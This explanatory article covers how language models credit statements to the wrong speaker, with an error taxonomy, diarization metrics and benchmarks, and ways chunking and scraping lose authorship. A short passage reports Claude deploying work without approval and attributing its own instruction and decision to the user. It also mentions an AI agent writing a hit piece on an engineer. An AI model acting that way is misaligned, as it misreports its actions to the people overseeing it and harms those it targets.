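# Speaker misattribution by language models in conversations, transcripts and retrieved documents

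## What speaker misattribution is

Speaker misattribution is crediting a statement in a source to someone who did not make it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this when they summarise a meeting, answer a question about a group chat or report what a web page contains. Researchers call the underlying task speaker attribution, which *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), a paper on models that process speech, describes as identifying who said what.

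Recognizing what was said and identifying who said it are separate abilities. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 12,000 items built from recordings of conversations, and found that they could capture what people had said but often failed to identify who had said it. That result concerns audio and the models of October 2025, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in the models of late 2026.

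### Background

A language model draws on what it learned in training and on its context window, the text it can read at one time. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer Anthropic, lists windows of up to one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adds that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. The 43 synthetic group chats in *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026), a test of AI memory, total 292,725 tokens. Whole conversations therefore often fit in the window, but the model can still confuse the speakers.

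Retrieval means finding stored passages that match a question and placing them in the model's input. The passages are usually chunks, short pieces that software has cut from a document beforehand. Systems retrieve chunks because only a fraction of a long document typically bears on a given question, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains. However, *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) points out that very small chunks lose the context a reader needs to interpret them. The lost context can include the speaker's name.

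An LLM judge is a language model used to score another model's answers. Such judges are cheap and scale well, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer order. Agreement figures also make judges look better than they are, since two graders who nearly always answer "correct" will usually agree by chance. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a comparison of 21 judge models, raw agreement overstated the judges' ability to discriminate by 33 to 41 percentage points. Several studies of speaker misattribution rely on LLM judges, so their numbers deserve some caution.

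### Speaker and subject

A message is more than its words. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAKERMEM-R1*, who design memory for assistants in group chats, write each message as four fields:

*u* = (*x*, *s*, *τ*, *c*)

Here *x* is the text, *s* the speaker (the person who said or wrote the words), *τ* the time and *c* the channel. The simplest form of speaker misattribution keeps *x* and changes *s*. A chat application fills in *s* automatically, but a language model usually receives one long run of text, in which only a speaker label, a name or tag, marks who produced a passage.

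The four fields do not record the subject, the person the message is about, who may or may not be the speaker. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, "Alice believes that Bob has agreed" comes from Alice and is about Bob. If Bob writes "I have agreed", he is both speaker and subject. Their system therefore stores both names with every fact it extracts. Many other systems store only one name. Owolabi found that existing memory frameworks file a remark by one member about another under the person who made it. Someone who later asks such a system about Bob may get nothing, because the remark is filed under Alice.

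Reports also nest inside one another, so a sentence often conveys claims from more than one source. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The sentence's author vouches that Trurit said this, but only Trurit vouches for the phasing out, which is therefore true according to Trurit and unknown according to the author. Annotation schemes are needed to keep such claims and their sources separate. The scheme for news text used in *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (2019) splits every attribution into a source, a cue (usually a verb such as "said" or "argued") and the content. The scheme in *Speaker attribution in German parliamentary debates with QLoRA-adapted large language models* (2023) is finer, with further roles for the addressee, the topic and the medium.

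Murzaku and Rambow asked seven language models to recover these layers from news text. They then sorted the best system's errors on claims from nested sources. In the largest group, 123 of 326 errors, the model named the wrong source, often the author of the text instead of the person or company whose claim the author was reporting. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rate can't be applied to current ones. The direction of the mistake is still informative, because it moves a claim from whoever made it to someone who only passed it on.

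### One thread and five errors

In an invented thread from a residents' group chat, Ana writes that a newspaper says Lee, a contractor, took bribes. Ben quotes her line and replies that the paper retracted the claim. Carla writes that she agrees with Ben. Dev asks for the link.

This short thread has most of the complications that matter. Ana is the speaker of the opening message and Lee is its subject. She relays a newspaper's claim that Lee took bribes but does not make that claim herself. Ben's message contains two people's words, although the speaker field reads "Ben" for all of it. Carla's message can't be understood without Ben's, and Dev's message asserts nothing.

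A faithful summary would be: "Ana wrote that a newspaper says Lee took bribes. Ben replied that the paper had retracted the story, and Carla agreed with him. Dev asked for the link." Speaker misattribution is also the general name for five kinds of error in reporting who said what.

| Error | Definition | False sentence about the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker swap | One participant's words go to another participant | "Ana said that the newspaper had retracted the story." |
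| Quoter error | Quoted words go to the person who quoted them | "Ben said that, according to a newspaper, Lee took bribes." |
| Speaker-subject confusion | Someone who reported, alleged or denied an act appears as the one who did it, or the reverse | "According to a newspaper, Ana took bribes." |
| Dropped attribution | What one person claimed appears as plain fact | "Lee took bribes." |
| Group overgeneralisation | One participant's view goes to the whole group | "The group agreed that the newspaper had retracted the story." |

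The speaker swap attributes Ben's correction to Ana, so she seems to have taken back her own news. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), one of several published error taxonomies, uses the term "speaker misattribution" for roughly this error alone. In one of its examples, a person in a chat calls a recipe "very yummy" and a faulty summary attributes the compliment to the assistant.

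The quoter error is harder to catch because anyone who searches the thread for the words about Lee will find them in a message labeled as Ben's and may conclude that the summary is right. But Ben repeated the words to correct them, so the summary attributes to him a claim he was disputing.

Speaker-subject confusion can happen in two directions. In the table, Ana relays an accusation but becomes the accused. The reverse error, "Lee said that he took bribes", turns an accusation into a confession. Zheng and colleagues give this reverse pattern as a typical error in group-chat memory, where a system rewrites Alice's judgment about Bob as something Bob reported about himself. Either error can have legal consequences when the sentence names a real person.

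Dropped attribution looks different from the others because the false sentence credits nobody. But once Ana and the newspaper are removed, along with Ben's correction, Lee's guilt becomes the summary's own claim. Ramnath and colleagues call this "viewpoint distortion" and connect it to the change from the "I" and "you" of conversation to the third person of a summary, in which "she said that she had" can shrink to "she had". They count it as a subjective error, acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in, say, a bank's record of a call with a client. That seems right, except that dropping the attribution is a problem only for claims about the world outside the conversation, which the conversation cannot prove. "Dev asked for the link" needs no attribution, since the thread itself shows him asking.

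Summarising this exchange as "the group agreed" would be a group overgeneralisation. Ana never answered Ben, and Dev's request for a link suggests, if anything, that he had not made up his mind. The mistake is easy to make because, after Carla's message, two of the four people hold the view and nobody contradicts them. In the systems they examined, Zheng and colleagues describe minority opinions that end up as group conclusions, and Owolabi describes the opposite error, in which the consensus replaces the view of the one member who dissented.

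The errors combine easily. "Residents say Lee took bribes" drops the newspaper and turns Ana into a crowd.

One measure of misattribution is the attribution error rate, the share of attributed claims in an output that name the wrong speaker. If a summary of the thread makes four attributed claims and credits one to the wrong person, the rate is 25 percent. An output can have a low rate and still contain some of the worst sentences in the table. "Lee took bribes" isn't counted because it attributes the claim to no one. "According to a newspaper, Ana took bribes" counts as correct because it names the right source, even though it accuses the wrong person.

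### Invented words and wrong documents

A fabricated quotation consists of words that appear nowhere in the source. If a summary of the thread had Carla say "Lee should never work here again", changing the speaker's name would not fix it, because nobody wrote that. In the standard example from 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an *Editor’s Note* retracting an article that credited AI-generated quotations to a source who never said them. The article was about an AI agent that had produced a hit piece on an engineer, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns users that Claude can display convincing quotes with no basis in fact.

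An editor can catch a fabricated quote by searching the source for its words. If the quote is real but misattributed, that search will find it, and a hurried editor may not go on to check who said it.

Speaker misattribution is different from citing the wrong document. In research on language models, "attribution" mostly means linking generated text to the documents that support it, rather than identifying who said something. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on such linking. Systems cited evidence by whole document in 43 percent of the papers, by paragraph in 40 percent and by sentence in only 12 percent. Suppose Ben said in a thread that a story had been retracted. Asked who said this, a model might answer "Ana" and link to the thread. The speaker is wrong but the link is correct, so a document-level check would not detect the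 error. A model could also correctly name Ben but link to the wrong thread, which would be a citation error.

A citation can link to the right source but name the wrong author. Lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright case used Claude on a citation in a 2025 court filing. Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting citation had the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, but a false author and title.

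A conversation between a user and an assistant is a boundary case, since it also has two speakers. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) describes Claude writing itself an instruction and then insisting that the user had given it. In one instance, Claude decided that Dwyer's typos were intentional, deployed the work anyway and credited the decision to him. This fits the definition of a speaker swap because the words exist and belong to the other party. Dwyer first blamed the software around the model, which may have mislabelled the messages, but readers then reported similar behaviour in other products, including ChatGPT. The evidence is a handful of anecdotes, which don't establish how often the error occurs or what causes it.

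### How correct words make a false report

Suppose Ben wrote that a newspaper had retracted a story, and Ana didn't. The sentence "Ben said that the paper had retracted the story" is true even if Ben was mistaken about the retraction, but "Ana said that the paper had retracted the story" is false even if the retraction happened. Checking whether a statement is true therefore can't establish who said it, and a summary can get all the facts and wording right and still misreport what every person in it said.

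Measures that compare words have the same weakness, and a small calculation shows how bad it can get. Zheng and colleagues use a score called token-F1, which reduces the model's answer and the reference answer to sets of distinct words, *A* and *G*. With *p* as the share of *A* that also appears in *G*, and *r* as the share of *G* that also appears in *A*, the score is

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

Suppose the reference is "Ben said the newspaper retracted the story", which has six distinct words. The false answer "Ana said the newspaper retracted the story" shares five of them, so *p* and *r* are both 5/6 and the score is 0.83. The correct answer "Ben told everyone that the paper withdrew its report" has nine distinct words but shares only "Ben" and "the" with the reference, so *p* is 2/9, *r* is 1/3 and the score is 0.27. The false answer scores about three times as high as the correct one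 because the metric gives a name the same weight as any other word.

When Zheng and colleagues switched on an extra search step in their system and ran it on Owolabi's group chats, the word-overlap score rose from 27.4 to 32.7 percent, but accuracy, as an LLM judge scored it, fell from 69.2 to 64.9 percent. Their explanation is that an answer can overlap heavily with the reference and still be wrong because it brings in extra people or applies a statement to the wrong person or group.

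## How recordings become transcripts with speaker names

A chat application stores the sender of each message, but a sound recording has no speaker labels. Software has to add them, and if it makes mistakes, a language model that later summarises the meeting will work from the wrong labels.

The usual process is to transcribe the words, separate the voices, match the words to the voices and then name the speakers. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, followed these steps for more than 25,000 city council meetings from 115 Californian cities.

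### From sound to names

Speech recognition turns audio into words with timestamps. Martin and Venugopal used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which outputs text without identifying the speakers.

Diarization divides the recording into stretches by voice to establish who spoke when. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) describes how pyannote, the toolkit used for the council meetings, does this. It cuts the audio into overlapping pieces and finds the speech in each. A neural network then converts each stretch of speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar voices. Finally, the software groups similar embeddings and gives each group an arbitrary label, such as "Speaker 2".

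Software joins the two results mostly by comparing timestamps, assigning each word to the voice that was active when it occurred. This works badly when the recogniser's segments don't line up with the speakers' turns. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real meeting. One participant said "I can explain it", another said "Yeah", a third asked a question about the code, and the first participant answered. Google's recogniser returned all four turns as one segment. The software allowed only one speaker per segment, so it attributed the whole exchange to the person who had said only "Yeah".

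The next step is to match each speaker label to a name, which Martin and Venugopal did by giving each transcript to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Council meetings are among the easiest recordings for this because members of the public almost always have to introduce themselves. The researchers checked the results against 1,300 hand-labelled speakers. Where both the model and the human labellers had found a name, the surnames matched only 74 percent of the time, and most of the mismatches were names attached to the wrong speaker rather than invented names. If the model wrongly decides that Speaker 2 is Ben, that single mistake attributes everything Speaker 2 said in the meeting to Ben.

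In most meetings people don't introduce themselves, so there is less evidence of who is speaking. *VieSpeaker* (2026), a project that labels voices in Vietnamese videos, prompts its model to assign a name only on explicit evidence, such as a self-introduction or someone addressing the speaker directly. Direct address is easy to misread, though, because the person who says "Thanks, Ben" is usually not Ben. *TIDES* (2026), which presents a dataset of group conversations, uses this pattern by counting how often each speaker mentions each name, on the assumption that people rarely say their own.

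### Where the labels go wrong

The best evidence on the causes of misattribution comes from *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven transcription systems on 32.7 hours of meetings, podcasts, films and other recordings, mainly in Chinese and English. It measured the share of utterances credited to the wrong speaker separately from errors in the transcribed words.

Overlapping speech impaired attribution the most. Within the same recordings, utterances that overlapped with someone else's for at least half their length had attribution error rates 4.2 to 19.1 percentage points higher than utterances with no overlap. The software usually detected that someone was talking. Depending on the system, it assigned 71 to 93 percent of the overlapped speech to at least one speaker, but only 31 to 63 percent to the correct one.

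Even when people took turns speaking, all seven systems attributed more of one person's words to the other when the two voices were more alike, although the correlations were modest (0.25 to 0.32). Attribution errors also rose by 1.5 to 4.2 points within half a second of a change of speaker, while word errors showed no significant change.

Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that segments under half a second accounted for less than 5 percent of the speech that diarizers missed, and that most of the missed speech was at the edges of longer turns. But duration is a poor measure of importance here, since "no" takes less than half a second to say. Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, noticed that VibeVoice, a transcription system built on a language model, often kept only the dominant voice when speakers overlapped and dropped the short responses.

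*MS-Bench* compared recordings from the same dataset, and those with more speakers tended to have more attribution errors in all six systems included in this analysis. The association remained significant in four of the systems after an adjustment for overlapping speech. Lanzendörfer and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for the best diarizer they tested, the commercial PyannoteAI, which made fewer errors with five or more speakers than with two. Their comparison is less fair, however, because nearly all their recordings with five or more speakers were television programmes and public events with little overlap, while most of the two-speaker recordings were phone calls.

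Poor sound quality mostly made the transcribed words less accurate and had little effect on speaker attribution. Readers therefore can't judge whether the speaker names are right by how clean the text looks.

### Diarization error rate and cpWER

The standard measure of diarization is the diarization error rate, or DER:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech

All four quantities are durations. Missed speech is speech the software failed to detect, a false alarm is speech it detected where there was none, and speaker confusion is speech it attributed to the wrong person. Only speaker confusion is misattribution. In *Indic DiarBench* (2026), a test covering 22 Indian languages, the best system had a DER of 16.0 percent, including 5.9 points from speaker confusion. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, had a DER of 74.0 percent.

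Diarization error rate (DER) adds together missed speech, non-speech marked as speech, and speaker confusion, so a lower total can hide an increase in speaker confusion. *When Forgetting Looks Like Improvement* (2026) reports that this can happen when a diarizer is adapted to new recordings, because it gets better at detecting speech but confuses speakers more often. Published DERs are also hard to compare because some researchers leave overlapping speech out of the score, and many ignore errors within a quarter or half a second of a turn's boundary.

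DER doesn't look at words at all. The usual measure that does is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER, which *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020), a competition in transcribing dinner parties, used for its scoring. It builds on the ordinary word error rate, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. To compute cpWER, one collects all the words of each real speaker *k* into a text *R*(*k*), and all the words under each transcript label into a text *H*. One then tries every matching *π* of speakers to labels and keeps the best:

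cpWER = min over *π* of Σ *e*(*R*(*k*), *H*(*π*(*k*))) / *N*

Here *e* counts the word errors between two texts, the sum runs over all speakers, and *N* is the total number of words spoken.

Suppose that Ana and Ben hold a short meeting and the software gets every word right:

| Real speaker | Words | Label in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Both tests failed again last night | Speaker 1 |
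| Ben | Then we should delay the launch | Speaker 2 |
| Ana | I will tell our client | Speaker 2 |

The ordinary word error rate is zero. For cpWER, the natural matching is Ana with Speaker 1 and Ben with Speaker 2. Ana's text then lacks five words she said (five deletions), and Ben's has five he didn't say (five insertions), which makes 10 errors in 17 words, or 59 percent. The opposite matching produces 12 substitutions, or 71 percent, so cpWER takes the lower figure. cpWER counts a sentence under the wrong label twice, once for each person. DER counts it once, and would be 29 percent if every word took equally long to say. The practical result, which neither score measures, is that the transcript shows Ben promising to tell the client.

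Since cpWER also counts misheard words, a bad score doesn't prove bad attribution. But it catches some errors that DER misses, such as a mix-up between two people speaking at the same time (*Once more Diarization*, 2024).

It is unclear whether separate modules or a single model achieve a lower cpWER. On office meetings recorded with one microphone, Tawara and colleagues found a cpWER of 23.2 percent for a modular system called DiCoW, 35.8 percent for VibeVoice and 39.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. In *MS-Bench*, published in October 2026, the best single model did better, with 22.0 percent against 43.3 percent for a pipeline of pyannote and a separate recogniser. *MS-Bench* did not test DiCoW, and its pipeline was simpler, so the later result doesn't overturn the earlier one.

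### One identity across meetings

cpWER does not check whether the names are correct, because it uses whichever matching of speakers gives the lowest error. If the software transcribed and separated Ana's and Ben's words perfectly but swapped their names, cpWER would still be zero. It also matches speakers separately for each recording. If "Voice 7" is Ana in Monday's meeting and Ben in Tuesday's, both transcripts can score zero, but a search of the archive for Voice 7 will return words from both people.

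In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) use speaker-identified cpWER (SI-cpWER) to address the second problem. The formula is the same, except that a single matching *π* must apply to the whole collection of recordings. In the Voice 7 example, any *π* will be wrong about at least one meeting.

The study tested eight systems on 129 office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and dinner-party recordings. The table gives the average over the three conditions, in percent.

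| System | cpWER | SI-cpWER |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 40.5 | 54.8 |
| SE-DiCoW | 41.9 | 55.2 |
| ThyVoice | 46.9 | 47.1 |
| PyannoteAI | 49.6 | 59.8 |
| AssemblyAI | 50.8 | 61.3 |
| WhisperX | 59.2 | 67.3 |
| OpenAI | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| Deepgram | 72.7 | 76.0 |

ThyVoice rises from third place on cpWER to first on SI-cpWER, and the other seven systems keep their order. ThyVoice, the researchers' own system, used its own method of recognising people across meetings, while the researchers attached PyannoteAI's voice-matching service to all the others. Much of its lead also comes from the dinner parties, where ElevenLabs's error rate rose from 44.3 percent on cpWER to 74.2 percent on SI-cpWER and ThyVoice's rose only from 53.8 to 55.2 percent. Those figures come from two long recordings, which the researchers cut into five-minute pieces to imitate separate meetings. On the clean office meetings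 the two were close (34.9 percent for ThyVoice and 36.1 percent for ElevenLabs), and SE-DiCoW, an academic system, beat both with 32.2 percent.

So the ranking is weak evidence for buying ThyVoice, but the metric measures a real problem. The clean office meetings had 12 participants in total, but the setup built on OpenAI's transcripts produced 71 identities for them, and the one built on PyannoteAI's produced 75. A search for everything one participant had said would have returned only a fraction of it.

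### Models that answer from text or sound

A wrong answer about a meeting may come from a bad transcript or from the model that read it. Kwon and colleagues' M3-SLU benchmark can separate these causes because, in one condition, two small language models received human-made transcripts with every speaker label correct. The benchmark has 4,926 questions about the content of a conversation and 7,947 true-or-false questions about whether the same person said or did two things.

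Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, answered 95.8 percent of the content questions correctly but only 57.9 percent of the same-speaker questions, where guessing would get about half right. Mistral, with 7 billion, scored 87.2 and 54.1 percent. When Llama worked from automatic transcripts instead, transcription errors lowered its content score by 17 points, to 78.6 percent. Its same-speaker score fell only slightly, to 56.2 percent, but it had little room to fall because it was already close to chance with perfect labels.

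Kwon and colleagues gave two small models accurate transcripts, and the results show that better transcription alone would not have fixed these models' failures to track speakers. Two small models are not enough to support the paper's broader conclusion that current models consistently fail at this even with accurate transcripts. A larger Mistral model, with 24 billion parameters, answered 65.4 percent of the same-speaker questions correctly from flawed transcripts, which is better than either small model did with accurate ones, but nobody tested it on the accurate ones.

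Some newer models take the audio directly instead of a transcript, which should let them use the voices. *HEAR Who Said What* tests whether they do. Its roughly 2,400 questions include pairs about the same conversation, one using the original clip and the other using a version in which one line is spoken in a clone of a different participant's voice. The words are identical, but the correct answer changes. A model that ignores voices and relies on what each person would plausibly say will give the same answer to both questions and must get one wrong.

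On the original clips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 20 models tested, correctly answered 96.2 percent of the questions about which lines came from the same person. It got both versions right in only 47.6 percent of pairs. Qwen3-Omni, an open model, scored 59.5 and 8.6 percent. Much of what looks like speaker recognition is therefore guessing from what was said. This often works, because the person who raised the budget probably also asked the follow-up question about costs. It fails when someone says something out of character, and those remarks are often the most important ones to credit correctly in a summary.

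The altered lines are synthetic, so the artificial sound itself might cause a model's errors, although human checkers discarded unnatural clips. In a more direct test from the same benchmark, Gemini picked the right voice for a given sentence 94.1 percent of the time, so it has some ability to use voices.

### Repairs

In the same paper, researchers trained Qwen3-Omni on conversations with swapped voices and rewarded it for writing out a speaker-labelled transcript before answering. Its score on the same-speaker pairs rose from 8.6 to 70.8 percent. It also improved on recordings of real people. In 50 short conversations where it had to match a voice to a stated preference, its accuracy rose from 50 percent (chance) to 98 percent.

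Another approach has a language model use the context to revise doubtful speaker labels. *From Who Said What to Who They Are* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2025) applied this to conversations between patients and clinicians and reduced errors by 29.7 percent relative to its baseline. Patients and clinicians tend to say very different things, so content is a good guide to who is speaking. Among colleagues with similar jobs, the method could introduce the kind of guesswork that HEAR exposes.

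Voice samples identify speakers more directly, provided the samples are clean. In an experiment on 20 meetings, Vispute and colleagues let overlapping speech into the samples their system used to recognise people. The cpWER barely changed (42.5 to 42.9 percent), but SI-cpWER rose from 41.4 to 67.8 percent. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the meeting-notes company Otter.ai, tested how often systems name the right person for tasks agreed in a meeting. Given only the audio of synthetic meetings, a system built on OpenAI's models was right 48.5 percent of the time and one built on Gemini 6.9 percent. With voice samples, slides and internal emails as well, they reached 69.0 and 63.0 percent. The study added these materials all at once, so the share of the improvement due to voice samples is unknown.

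A system built by He, Guan and colleagues lets meeting participants correct speaker labels during the meeting. Each participant first records a few seconds of speech. The software then shows a short running summary, and a participant who spots a mistake can say, for instance, that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. A language model finds the passage and changes its label, and the software keeps the audio as another sample of Rosa's voice.

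On 16 recorded meetings, software that used people's corrections to speaker labels lowered the diarization error rate from 36.3 to 24.7 percent and speaker confusion from 22.1 to 10.4 percent. An automatic step that splits segments containing several voices lowered confusion to 17.3 percent on its own. Relabelling the passages that people complained about did not lower it further (17.7 percent). The corrections helped when the software also used them as voice samples, because it then made fewer mistakes later in the meeting.

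In this experiment, GPT-4o played the complaining participants. It could consult the true transcript, and it issued a correction about every 105 seconds. Real people may be less attentive. In a small trial, three of the paper's co-authors used a simpler prototype in conversations totalling 51 minutes. They made 13 corrections, of which the software detected 9. A typical correction took 18.5 seconds, and the corrections took nearly 8 percent of the meeting time in total.

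## How scraping and splitting separate words from their authors

Forum software records who wrote each post and prints the name beside it, which gives a web page an advantage over a recording. Programs that prepare pages for a language model often discard that information. In the usual process, as *Tessera* (2026) describes it, an extractor turns the page into plain text, the text is cut into chunks of fixed length, and the best few chunks go to the model. Each of these steps can separate a statement from its author.

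### From forum page to plain text

HTML, the code behind a web page, consists of elements nested inside one another. Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev had their exchange about Lee on a residents' forum instead of in a group chat. Each post would have its own element, with the username in a smaller element beside the text. A reply might be nested inside the post it answers, and a browser would show the nesting as indentation. Ben's copy of Ana's sentence would be in a quotation block inside his post.

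An extractor keeps a web page's main content and removes what its designers consider clutter, such as menus and advertisements. In *Dripper*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tell human annotators to keep articles, comments and forum posts but exclude usernames and timestamps, which they class as automatically generated metadata. Their prompt for labelling almost a million training pages likewise keeps quotations but drops the names of the people who posted them. It treats author names in general as auxiliary information, so a news article loses its byline, although a page about a book may keep the book's author.

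Under those rules, the forum thread might come out like this:

> The newspaper says Lee took bribes. They retracted that story. Ben, flat 12. I agree with Ben. Does anyone have the link?

The plain text doesn't mark where one person stops and the next begins. Ana's sentence occurs twice, in her own post and in Ben's quotation, so it looks as if two people made the claim or one person insisted on it. The retraction then reads as if the same writer had taken the claim back, and reading it that way would be a speaker swap. "Ben, flat 12" is Ben's signature, which the forum adds below each of his posts and this extractor failed to remove. The page layout made clear that it belonged to the post above, but in plain text it could equally be a label for the sentence after it, which would make Ben appear to be agreeing with his own post.

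Many extractors have trouble recovering forum posts. In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) ran 13 of them on 1,497 web pages and measured how much the extracted words overlapped with a reference text. For the six extractors with published results by page type, F1 scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 on articles and from 0.52 to 0.79 on the 113 forum pages. Some extractors remove any element with a comment-related name as clutter, which on a forum deletes the discussion itself.

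Larger language models do much better. Liu and colleagues scored extractors by the overlap in five-token sequences between their output and a reference text. On conversational pages, the widely used extractor Trafilatura scored 0.58 and their own small model 0.85. When they replaced the small model with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were 0.94 and 0.95. By late 2025, strong models could therefore recover nearly all of the benchmark's reference text. But that text leaves out usernames, so an extractor that returns every post and no names gets a perfect score.

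Neither benchmark scores authorship. Foley's reference files have a field for the page's author, but the published results don't cover it, and a single field could not record who wrote each post on a forum page. The main score also ignores word order, so it would stay the same if an extractor swapped Ana's and Ben's names.

Excluding usernames may also affect what models learn in training. *AICC* (2025), which presents a training corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens, applies the same rule in the benchmark for its extractor, so forum threads in that corpus probably lack names too.

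One remedy is to give the model the HTML itself. *HtmlRAG* (2024) argued for keeping HTML because converting it to plain text loses information. However, *PIXELRAG* (2026) found that a system that searched and read raw HTML did worse than one that used plain text on nearly every benchmark. The search worked about as well as it did with plain text, but the model reading the results struggled with the tags. Raw pages are also long, averaging 44,590 tokens in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, against 6,960 after simplification.

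The comparison in *PIXELRAG* used questions about Wikipedia, where authorship hardly matters, so HTML could still be worth the extra tokens for questions about who wrote what. But it is probably unnecessary, because an extractor could write "Ben, replying to Ana" before a post and mark the start and end of each quotation, using only a few tokens per post.

### Who replied to whom

Carla's "I agree with Ben" is still clear after the thread is flattened, but people often write only "Agreed". That endorses whatever message it answers, so a reader who doesn't know which message that was can't tell whose view Carla shares.

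In *Multimodal Conversation Structure Understanding*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2025) define a message's parent as the earlier message it directly replies to. A message that opens a new conversation is its own parent, and a thread is the set of messages connected by these links. In the example, Ana's post is the parent of Ben's, and Ben's is the parent of Carla's. Dev's question could be a reply to either Ana or Ben. He wants to read the accusation if he is replying to Ana, and the retraction if he is replying to Ben.

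Chat logs often mix several conversations in one stream without recording which message answers which. Separating them is called conversation disentanglement. According to *APO-DD* (2026), systems usually first decide whether each message starts a conversation or answers a particular earlier message, and then group the messages by these links. Early systems relied on shared words, the time between messages, speakers' identities and mentions of usernames. An extractor that removes usernames and timestamps deletes most of those clues along with the indentation.

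Language models did poorly at this task at first. *APO-DD* reviews results in which GPT-4o mini, trained for the task, beat the larger GPT-4o without that training but lost to methods that don't use large language models. Chang and colleagues tested models from early 2025 on 200 clips from four television series. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 89.5 out of 100 on reply links, below the 92.7 achieved by simply assuming that every line answers the one before it.

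That rule suits television dialogue because the characters mostly take turns, but it would probably do worse in a busy group chat. More worryingly, errors accumulate quickly. Although most of Gemini's individual links were right, it scored only 34.6 on reproducing whole threads exactly, since one wrong link can join two conversations or split one.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), a study of students' discussions, models agreed best with human coders on explicit links and less well on those a reader has to infer. Agreement was among the lowest when a speaker resumed an earlier thought after an interruption. A model that misses such a link may attribute the thought to the person who interrupted.

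### Chunks without names

Splitting a transcript into chunks can separate words from their speaker labels, even when every label is correct. The label usually appears only once, at the start of a turn, so the later chunks of a long turn don't include it. For example, a 900-word speech split into 250-word chunks leaves at least three chunks without the speaker's name.

Suppose Ben talks about Lee at a residents' meeting and Carla speaks next. The chunker cuts Ben's turn in three:

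| Chunk | Text | Names in the chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben's label, then "A newspaper accused Lee of taking bribes." | Ben, Lee |
| 2 | "I checked two years of his invoices and found nothing wrong." | None |
| 3 | "He should still stop bidding until the audit ends." Then Carla's label and "When is the audit?" | Carla |

If someone asks who wants Lee to stop bidding, the best match is chunk 3, where the only name is Carla's. If someone asks what Ben said about Lee, the best match is probably chunk 1, which has both names. It contains the accusation but not Ben's defence of Lee, so Ben looks like an accuser. The defence is in chunk 2, which names neither man, so a search for either name may miss it.

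The search method adds a problem of its own. A model turns the question and each chunk into embeddings, which for text are similar when the meanings are similar. Software then compares the question's embedding **q** with each chunk's embedding **c**:

similarity = (**q** · **c**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**c**‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. In a meeting-search baseline from *Don't Just Listen, Try Planning* (2026), the model receives the ten utterances with the highest similarity, or fewer if some score below 0.25.

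The retrieval score mostly measures whether two texts share a topic, so it is a poor guide to whether a speaker believes a claim or is only repeating it. For the question "Did Lee take bribes?", Ana's sentence ranks high and so does Ben's quotation of it. Ben's own words, "They retracted that story", mention neither Lee nor bribes, so they will probably rank lower. If the chunker has separated them from the quotation, the model may receive the accusation twice, the second time under Ben's name, without the correction. Reading the input more carefully would not help, because the correction isn't in it.

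Repetition makes the problem worse because there is room for only a few chunks. Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *ORDER*, found a related effect when they searched French parliamentary debates and two newspapers from 1887. The debates were more than 30 times as large as the newspapers combined. Passages from the debates made up 80.6 percent of the top three search results, even on questions whose evidence was only in the newspapers.

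Pellet and colleagues then excluded collections that a classifier judged irrelevant and gave each remaining collection the same number of places. Answer accuracy rose from 31.0 to 48.1 percent, although the same language model wrote and graded the answers. Reserving places for each participant in a discussion might similarly protect a rebuttal, but their experiment did not test that.

### Different people with the same name

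A search for a name can also bring together passages about people who share only that name. For *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to write 36,098 questions about names like this. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. A small Llama 2 model answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

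The benchmark's term for this is a merged answer, one that combines facts about several people or things without the names that would tell them apart. When five models received only relevant documents, 19 to 23 percent of their answers were merged. Two worked examples in the prompt lowered GPT-4's share of merged answers from 21.0 to 12.8 percent and raised its share of complete answers from 38.9 to 58.6 percent. The other four models gave merged answers about as often as before. The models date from 2023, and the questions cover lakes and temples as well as people, so these are not current rates for mixing up one person with another.

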